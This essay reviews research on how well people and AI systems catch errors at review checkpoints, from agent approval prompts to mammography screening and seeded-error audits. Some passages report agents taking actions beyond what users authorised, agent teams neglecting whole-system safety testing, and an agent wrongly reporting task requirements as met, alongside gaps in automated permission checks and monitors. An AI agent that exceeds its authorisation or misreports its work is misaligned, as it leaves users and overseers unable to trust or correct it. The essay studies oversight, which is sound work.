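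Fuller prompts helped people tell forbidden actions from legitimate ones, but people also refused more legitimate actions, so part of the gain came from a greater willingness to refuse. By the signal detection formulas, discrimination (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the plainest prompt to 1.8 with the fullest, while the threshold for refusing (c) fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. If only the threshold had changed, people with the fullest prompt would have caught about 67% of forbidden actions instead of 76%, and refused 21% of legitimate ones instead of 14%.

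Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common forbidden actions are. Suppose they make up 1% of 1,000 requests, and people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the study. Reviewers shown the consequence prompt would stop about three more forbidden actions than those shown the plainest prompt, but would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. They would take nearly five more hours if the median times are typical. A company might accept the extra refusals and time for requests to send files outside the company, but not for requests to rename a folder.

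The consequence prompt didn't help with the most tangled cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 out of 30 of these whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. The statements in the study were always correct, but in real use, software would have to work them out by tracking which data went into which file. In a separate test, the researchers' software flagged 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and 51 of 80 when parts of the record were missing. The researchers sensibly propose next showing reviewers some wrong or incomplete statements to see how many they catch.

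### Green ticks and false confidence

A display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of a web agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between summaries and only 12 people took part. But the flowchart's poor result fits the earlier pattern, in which people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

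The researchers then built the list into the redesigned display mentioned earlier. The display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant screenshots and steps. Another 12 people, all employees of a large technology firm, judged four answers with this display and four with the agent's ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

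| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display but caught no more of them. With the ordinary record, they were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The study was too small to settle either the speed or the confidence result, because the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excluded zero and the interval for the time saved on caught errors included zero.

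Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled participants. The researchers had prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. One participant said that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". The researchers also note that participants could use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays.

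The consequence prompt avoided both features, since it took its facts from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's description, and gave no verdict. Copying both choices seems wise, although neither study tested them separately. A team could test the effect of the ticks by showing them to some reviewers and giving others the same facts without them, then comparing how confident each group is when it misses an error.

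Reviewers also need to see what the agent failed to find. One participant in the second study ranked the list of requirements first for this reason, and said the other two summaries conveyed confidence that had little basis. In the aquarium task, a line reading "youth price not found, estimated" would have shown the reviewer the cause of most of the wrong answers.

### Specific questions

The wording of a checklist can matter a great deal. In a simulation in Toronto, ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps that a colleague, played by an actor, had programmed. The nurses also had their own patients to look after, and actors interrupted them. Each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one.

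| Planted error | What the revised checklist changed | Caught with old checklist | Caught with revised checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | Put the items in the order of the pump's screens | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong patient | Added an item to compare the armband with the drug label | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Label doesn't match the prescription | Nothing | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Prescription is clinically wrong | Added a reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

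The old checklist already told nurses to check the armband, but in a general instruction at the top of the form. Turning it into an item that they had to complete raised the catch rate from 15% to 80%, and the check still took about two minutes. (The published overall catch rates, 38% and 55%, don't match these counts, which give 48% and 58%. The result for wrong patients is too large for this to matter much.)

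The general reminder did not help. Many approval screens offer little more than the same kind of instruction, such as "Review this and confirm it looks right." Better wording might not have been enough for the clinical errors, since a nurse had to know the treatment well to notice them. The researchers suggested separating that kind of judgement from the routine comparisons, because people may find it hard to switch between the two.

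*Development and validation of a checklist* tested a checklist of specific items on software-generated radiotherapy plans. The checklist raised physicists' detection of errors in the overall scaling of the dose from 25% to 75%. For another planted error, a dose to the target area that did not match the prescription, detection rose from 50% to 100% among physicists, but only from 0% to 17% among less experienced residents. Reviewers still need to be able to recognise an error when a checklist directs them to it.

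A specific list might also draw reviewers' attention away from errors it leaves out. A team testing such a list should plant both listed and unlisted errors. If it plants only listed ones, it will learn only whether reviewers find those.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer can also work out an answer before seeing the model's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps online with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or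 click a button.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing step and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing steps thus recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The steps also reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%.

But across all the meals, people did about equally well with and without a forcing step (57% and 56%). The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so accuracy on those must have fallen from roughly 72% to 67% with the step. A pipeline with few errors could lose more accuracy from such a step than it gains, unless someone settles disagreements instead of letting the reviewer's answer stand.

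People found the forcing steps more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs. The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a later medical trial, compared the two orders directly. It randomised 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either at the start of a case or after writing down their own assessment. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of seeing the AI first was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, at 8.9 percentage points. Answering first took about a minute longer per case,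 though this could also be due to chance.

This trial provides little evidence about catching errors, because nobody planted any and the model alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. When a model is that good, a procedure that makes people rely on it less will tend to lower their scores, even if it also helps them catch its rare mistakes.

In the trial, physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the model, which was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. It appeared from the transcripts that it hadn't done so. If a team wants two independent answers, it should also keep the reviewer's answer from the model.

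The order of items on a form can also undermine a blind check. The old chemotherapy checklist began with the total dose, which appeared on the prescription and the label but not on the pump. Nurses who worked from the top saw the expected values before they read the pump. The revised checklist began with the pump, but nurses caught no more wrong settings. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the problem, because nurses now expected the prescription to match what they had copied from the pump.

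*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with AI advice in pathology, describes a way to measure how far people move towards a model's answer:

shift = |final − own| ÷ (|final − model| + |final − own|)

If a reviewer first estimates 20%, sees the model's 40% and settles on 35%, they have moved 15 of the 20 points toward the model's answer, so the shift is 0.75. A shift of 0 means they kept their own answer, and 1 means they adopted the model's. A high shift is fine when the model is right, but a team should worry if the shift is just as high on cases where the reviewer's first estimate was right and the model was wrong.

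Asking reviewers questions about the model's plan is a lighter form of cognitive forcing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

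People who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed plans least often. Their advantage was significant over people who answered the what-if question but not over those who answered no question. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, instead linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. The two analyses also give opposite results on whether people were more accurate on flawed or sound plans, so the outcome may have been coded backwards in one of them. Until someone resolves this, the experiment only weakly supports using either question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on what reviewers prefer.

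### Rewriting a weak checkpoint

Imagine that the extraction checkpoint in the gallbladder review reads, in full, "Review the extracted data and approve." A reviewer can comply by scrolling through the model's table. The instruction combines a primed check with a general reminder, and doesn't say what should happen if a number is wrong. A stronger version would settle these points in advance:

| Point to settle | Instruction |
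|---|---|
| What to extract again | For each outcome in the main analysis, the name of each treatment group, its number of patients and its number of events |
| From which source | The full trial report. If a trial register gives a different number, use the report and note the difference |
| How to keep it blind | Fill in a blank form. The software hides the model's table, summary and page references until the reviewer submits it |
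| What to check afterwards | Compare the model's other entries with the report, and search the report for relevant outcomes that the table lacks |
| What counts as a discrepancy | Any difference in a count, any numbers matched to the wrong group, and any value that only one of the two found |
| Who settles it | A third person, who reads the report before seeing either answer, then records the decision and the page |
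| What to rerun | The pooled estimate, the measure of how well the trials agree, the charts, and every passage that relies on them |
| When to reject the table | If the first five trials contain more than two discrepancies that turn out to be the model's errors, someone extracts all the data again |

Suppose a report gives 12 biliary complications among 100 patients who had keyhole surgery and 6 among 100 who had open surgery, but the model swaps the two groups, so the odds ratio for keyhole surgery comes out as 0.47 instead of 2.14. A reviewer who scrolls through the model's table sees two plausible numbers, both of which appear in the report. If the reviewer fills in the blank form instead, they write 12 beside keyhole surgery, and the software flags that the model has 6. The form asks for the name of each group because the student pairs described earlier corrected many wrong numbers but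 didn't reduce mix-ups between groups.

The blind part covers only the numbers behind the main results. This saves time and targets a weak spot, since errors were most common in numerical results in pilot data cited by *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*. The later trial, *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), suggested that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

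That trial also tested a popular alternative, in which software links each entry to its place in the report. People who verified entries with these links had errors in 17% of items, no better than with ordinary verification, though the links do make a table easier to audit later. The trial found only a small advantage for independent extraction, so the case for blind extraction of a few critical numbers depends partly on how much harm an error in them would do.

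Earlier figures from the same trial give a rough estimate of the extra time needed. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report that independent extraction took 52 minutes longer per study than verification for a median of 121 items, or about 26 seconds longer per item. With three main outcomes, the blind form has 18 entries and would add about eight minutes per trial, or two and a half hours for a review of 20 trials. Numbers from results sections probably take longer than the average item, so a team should time the form on a few trials before committing to it.

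Review practice already includes some of these instructions. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for evidence reviewers, Li, Higgins and Deeks advise planning how to resolve conflicts between sources. In the protocol in *An evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of geriatrician-led comprehensive geriatric assessment*, two people extract everything independently and a third resolves their differences. The team first tries the extraction form on ten trials and starts the full extraction only when agreement exceeds 80%. This is a good test of whether people understand the form in the same way, though two people can also agree on a wrong number.

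The rerun needs to update every result. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a meta-analysis of hospital admissions for heart failure in which someone had swapped the event counts of one trial's two groups. Correcting the swap moved the pooled risk ratio only from 0.73 to 0.78, and the treatment still appeared to work. But the estimated share of variation that reflects real differences between the trials, rather than chance, rose from 0% to 46%. A team that updated only the main result would still have reported that the trials were consistent.

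### Time and authority to reject

The strong checkpoint fails if the reviewer has no time for it. People who used the consequence prompt took about 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, 200 prompts take an hour and 50 minutes, and a reviewer with 20 minutes has six seconds for each. A team should therefore work out the total review time before it decides how many prompts to send.

A reviewer also has to be able to act on a doubt. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three of the 12 participants raised concerns about the agent's process but decided not to check. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the agent anyway. These participants had no boss, and no deadline beyond the hour-long session. A reviewer whose objection would delay a colleague's work has more reason to stay quiet.

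Simple arithmetic shows how the wrong incentives can waste a good reviewer's judgement. If correct decisions cost nothing, it makes sense to reject an item when:

chance of an error > cost of a needless rejection ÷ (cost of a needless rejection + cost of a miss)

If a missed error harms an organisation 19 times as much as a needless rejection, the organisation should want reviewers to reject any item with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. But a reviewer who hears mostly about needless delays, as described earlier, may weigh the two mistakes differently. If both mistakes are equally bad for the reviewer, they will reject only items they think are more likely wrong than right. They would release an item they thought had a 30% chance of being wrong, although the organisation would want it stopped. Training them to spot errors wouldn't change that decision.

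The rewritten checkpoint makes rejecting work less personally risky for the reviewer. A discrepancy stops the work by rule, so the reviewer doesn't have to argue that it matters, and a third person decides who was right. The deadline should also move automatically when the work stops, and whoever is responsible for the deadline should not be able to overrule the reviewer alone.

Reviewers may also need an option between approving and rejecting. Four of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked permission to act. In the invoice example, a reviewer could ask the agent to rebuild the file with totals only, or to show its contents first. These requests are less drastic than a rejection, so reviewers may make them when they are only slightly suspicious.

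A team could test whether a reviewer really has this authority by planting an obvious error in work due the same afternoon, with a safeguard to stop it from going out, and asking the reviewer afterwards what they saw. If the reviewer noticed the error and still approved the work, a clearer display or longer checklist won't solve the problem.

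## Can an AI reviewer replace the human check or strengthen it?

Most of the better checkpoints described so far take more of a reviewer's time. A language model can review work cheaply and doesn't get tired. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on finding errors in psychology papers, and the most successful one cost about 30 cents per paper. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 an automatic check had replaced approval prompts as the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan of Anthropic's coding agent.

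### Obvious danger and unclear permission

The experiment with 1,053 testers is the strongest evidence for replacing people at approval prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check did as well late in a session as early on. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that it let through.

The experiment's results don't include false alarms. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, quote Anthropic's earlier figures for real use, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions and missed 17% of unacceptable ones. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

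The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, but often an agent's action is ordinary and the reviewer has to judge whether the user authorised it. For example, an agent asked to delete old copies of some code might delete one that a colleague still needs. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the level of risk were not, then examined 253 actions that an agent took in response. An early version of Anthropic's check missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

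Part of the problem was that the check didn't examine 36.8% of the actions. But even among the 160 it did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it did not distinguish between them (a d′ of about zero).

Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose. By August 2026 Anthropic had also given the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, which should help with some of these cases. Nobody gave the same requests to human reviewers. People caught between 45% and 76% of forbidden actions in the invoice file experiment, depending on the prompt, but the user's instructions in that experiment were clear.

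### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer adds little protection if it tends to be wrong about the same things as the model that did the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | If models chose among wrong answers at random |
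|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong answers are tempting, and people would probably choose them too. But models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, an equally accurate model answers them separately, and a person checks only the questions where their answers differ. If the second model's mistakes were independent and random, with three wrong answers to choose from on each question, it would repeat one or two of the first model's 20 errors. If it instead got half of those 20 questions wrong, and chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it would repeat six, and the person would never check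 them because the two models agree.

Majority votes have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

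Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, any wrong answer that matched the grader's counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. A team that uses one model to grade another from the same company may therefore overestimate how well its pipeline performs.

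Finding errors in finished work is a different task from answering the same question. Song (2026) tested it in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. A new Claude session, which hadn't seen the original conversation, found 56 of them. Of the errors that session missed, a second Claude review found 8 and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 29.

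The two companies' models still missed many of the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all errors but only 31% of those the first Claude review missed. It may also just have been the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one from each model. Song used software to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and didn't check the matches by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that using the same model for a second review is a poor choice.

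Litvak's results make a stronger case for using several systems. Of 100 errors planted in ten papers, the best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

Combining the systems would also give a person far more to read. The 11 systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were mistaken.

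### Agents that leave safety to each other

Teams of AI agents can also fail as a group, much as people check less when someone else shares the task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. The researchers compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

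With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Teams tested the complete software less often than single agents did, so they found its failures less often. They were also less likely to fix the failures they found. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis. The agents stayed within their own assignments, which is often what users want, but none took responsibility for the whole system.

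Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back into the range that single agents achieved.

The sepsis score reflects both overlooked errors and a choice between safety and cost, so it isn't a catch rate. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was only 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model labelled their behaviour. Even so, a pipeline can easily have the same fault if each reviewer checks one stage and nobody checks the whole result.

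### How people and AI can share a review

An AI system's scores can determine how much human attention each item gets. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system scored each woman's risk of cancer. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

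The trial randomised 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports the number of readings and cancers found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
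| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared after screening, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the trial, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms. The difference in cancers that appeared after screening could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

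At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports using AI to direct people's attention, but not letting AI approve work that nobody sees. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much came from the marks.

Anthropic's automatic check goes further in replacing human review, since most actions run without anyone reviewing them. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. Among the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm was less common with the check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). But users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, so this is much weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

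AI can also point out possible errors and leave the decision to a person. OpenAI tested this with models trained to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. The models caught far more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

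When human reviewers started from a model's comments, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent bugs. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

People still have to sort through many comments from newer models. The best system in Litvak's test made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a large trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI had trouble telling important problems from minor ones, which makes a long list of comments hard to check in limited time.

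Showing all reviewers the same AI comments can also make their judgements less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, but the risk is another reason to have reviewers record their own findings before seeing the AI's.

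The third option is for a person and an AI system to judge separately, and a third party to resolve any disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from 45,602 British women. They replaced the second human reader with a Google system, and pairs of specialists settled the cases that needed a final decision. Several of the researchers work for Google.

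| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that at least one reader flagged | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers still flagged after the final decision | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| False alarms before the final decision | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| False alarms after the final decision | 3.5% | 3.2% |

(The catch rates are low because the study also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which readers may have had no chance of seeing.)

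The combination with AI did about as well as two people and needed 46% fewer initial readings, but it sent 53% more cases to the specialists. Before the specialists made the final decision, it was clearly better than two people at finding cancers. The specialists then removed most of the false alarms but also nearly all of that advantage. They overruled the AI system on 93 women who did have cancer.

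The specialists sometimes had good reason to disagree with the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the system marked the wrong place. In 24 others it marked only the right place, and the specialists still disagreed. A separate AI opinion can catch errors that people miss, but the benefit depends on whether the person who settles disagreements can recognise when the AI is right.

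*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious version. Human readers first made their usual decision without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against further tests but the AI disagreed, senior readers looked again. The AI could therefore prompt a second look but couldn't overturn a reader's decision to order further tests.

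### What a filter leaves for people to find

An automatic filter changes which errors people see. Suppose a coding agent issues 100,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, and a filter catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the safe ones. The two rates come from different tests of Anthropic's check, and the number of dangerous commands is invented.

| Commands | Total | Dangerous | Share that is dangerous |
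|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flagged | 489 | 89 | about 1 in 5 |
| Passed | 99,511 | 11 | about 1 in 9,000 |

A person who reviews only the flagged commands has a manageable workload and sees dangerous commands often enough to stay alert. But they can't catch any of the 11 dangerous commands that the filter passed, and if they approve 30% of those it flagged, another 27 will run and the combined catch rate will fall from 89% to 62%. For the most serious actions, it may be safer not to let one person override the filter.

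Checking the passed commands is much harder. Dangerous commands are nine times rarer among them, so the prevalence effect would probably make a person miss a larger share. The remaining ones are also harder to recognise. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the automatic check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). At that rate, a person who read all 99,511 passed commands would catch, on average, about half of one dangerous command.

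The testers saw their commands without a filter, so this difference reflects how hard the commands were to recognise. Reviewers who know that software has already approved something may do even worse, as radiologists did with cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Auditing a few randomly chosen commands that the filter passed can help a team estimate what it misses, but having people routinely review all of them would add almost nothing.

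### What a person still supplies

When a request is ambiguous, neither an automatic check nor another engineer can reliably tell from the record whether the user would have agreed to an action. The agent needs to ask the user, and it should ask about the missing detail ("Does this include the branch your colleague changed yesterday?") rather than for general approval. If the agent asks only when the answer would change what it does, the user has fewer prompts to read.

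People can also look for evidence that the pipeline doesn't contain. In the gallbladder review, a human reviewer could write to a trial's authors about an outcome missing from their report, or ask a surgeon whether a result makes sense. An AI reviewer could do some of this if it had web access, but not if it saw only the finished report.

Someone also has to answer for the decision. Sánchez contrasts a doctor's own diagnosis, for which an identified clinician is accountable, with algorithmic advice, where responsibility spreads across developers, the organisations that use the system and its users. Naming an accountable person doesn't by itself catch errors. A manager who signs off 99,511 commands that nobody could realistically read can't prevent a disaster, even if they take the blame for it. The accountable person also needs the authority to change or switch off the filter, and enough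 information to know when to do so.

People who use an AI reviewer also need to know whether it received all the material and finished the review. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had one company's model review work by another company's coding agent. A Claude model judged that the reviews raised at least one important point in 8 of 20 tasks. But the researchers' tests of their own software showed that an earlier version could accept a favourable verdict even if the reviewer had received only 1% of the material. They later found that the software could also count a review as complete after the reviewing program had crashed. They hadn't recorded the crashes, so they had to set aside 25 results from a follow-up study.

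## How can a checkpoint's catch rate be measured?

Organisations often record whether a review took place, but not what it caught. Software that counts a crashed review as complete is an extreme example. Completed sign-offs, high approval rates and confident reviewers can all occur alongside a low catch rate, as the hospital and coding studies showed.

Measuring a checkpoint's catch rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find, as well as how many the reviewers found. A reviewer who reports 12 errors a month may be catching 12 out of 13 or 12 out of 100. If the count falls to six, the pipeline may be making fewer errors or the reviewer may be missing more of them.

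Better measurements are rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in its field. At the leading AI companies, automated monitors watch what AI agents do, and people review a small part of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found no published test of how well these reviewers detect problems. It proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers.

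The share of planted flaws caught would measure the whole system's performance but show little about the reviewers. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, so a planted flaw would almost never reach them. To measure the reviewers' catch rate, a company would also have to put flaws directly into the transcripts the reviewers read.

### Planting known errors

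A checkpoint's catch rate can be measured with seeded errors, which are known errors planted in the work before it is checked. The catch rate is the number of seeded errors caught divided by the number planted.

The seeded errors should come from real failures, because the pipeline may never make an invented one. For the evidence review, a team could start with the odds ratio of 0.88 that should have been 2.15. The team should vary the type and difficulty of the errors, and include omissions as well as wrong values.

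Someone then has to check the answer key. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers planted rule violations in records of an agent's work and asked two language models to find them. One kind of planted violation broke two rules, so the original key counted some correct findings as false alarms. When a record contained two violations, the models usually reported only one. A test with one planted error per item can't reveal that weakness, so some items should contain two.

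Reviewers must not be able to tell the seeds from ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. They gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth and record number. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a seeded case.

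A seed must also have no effect outside the test. Evans and colleagues kept their planted cases out of the official results, and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. In a pipeline, the simplest safeguard is to put the seed only in what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did when it changed the text of a prompt but not the command behind it. However, this doesn't test whether a correction reaches the final report. To test that, the team has to run the seed through a copy of the pipeline whose output nobody can release.

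The team should score false alarms as well as catches, which is why half of the planted mammograms were normal. With both rates, it can use signal detection theory to separate reviewers' inability to tell errors from correct output from their reluctance to object. Finally, the team should keep a list of every seed outside the pipeline and block release until someone confirms that each one is gone.

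### Fake weapons at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected a fake threat onto 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests, so performance on the fake threats is relevant to how well screeners catch real ones.

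But the projected images overstated how well screeners detected threats. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. Some projected images are easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample and found that about a third had visible flaws or showed unrealistic situations. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. A team that reuses its seeded errors will also be unsure whether its reviewers have improved or just remember the errors.

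The airport's system couldn't measure a false alarm rate because it didn't separate mistaken suspicions from bags that screeners rejected for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water. A pipeline team can avoid this problem by asking reviewers to give a reason for each rejection.

Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback also has a drawback, because a screener who learns that a bag contains no fake threat may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A pipeline reviewer could make the same mistake if the software immediately shows whether a flagged error was planted, so the software should treat every objection as real until someone has examined it.

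### Planted errors in treatment plans

Radiotherapy researchers have used seeded errors to check how well physicists review treatment plans. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, chose the 17 errors from incident records that scored highest for frequency and severity, and put them into six mock patient charts. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would real ones. They had 113 chances to catch an error and caught 67% (95% interval 58% to 75%).

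| Planted error | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam centre in the reference image | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67% to 99% |
| Invalid quality test | 85% | 58% to 96% |
| Wrong beam centre in the planning software | 38% | 18% to 64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0% to 39% |

Nobody noticed the wrong scan, which is the most useful result, but the average doesn't show it. The average would also change with a different set of 17 errors, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

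Incident reports had given a much lower catch rate for physicists' plan reviews, 38%. That rate and the mock-chart rate cover different errors, and incident reports have their own biases. But the mock charts held about three planted errors each, far more than a normal chart, and the physicists had no patient waiting. I expect both differences raised the mock-chart rate.

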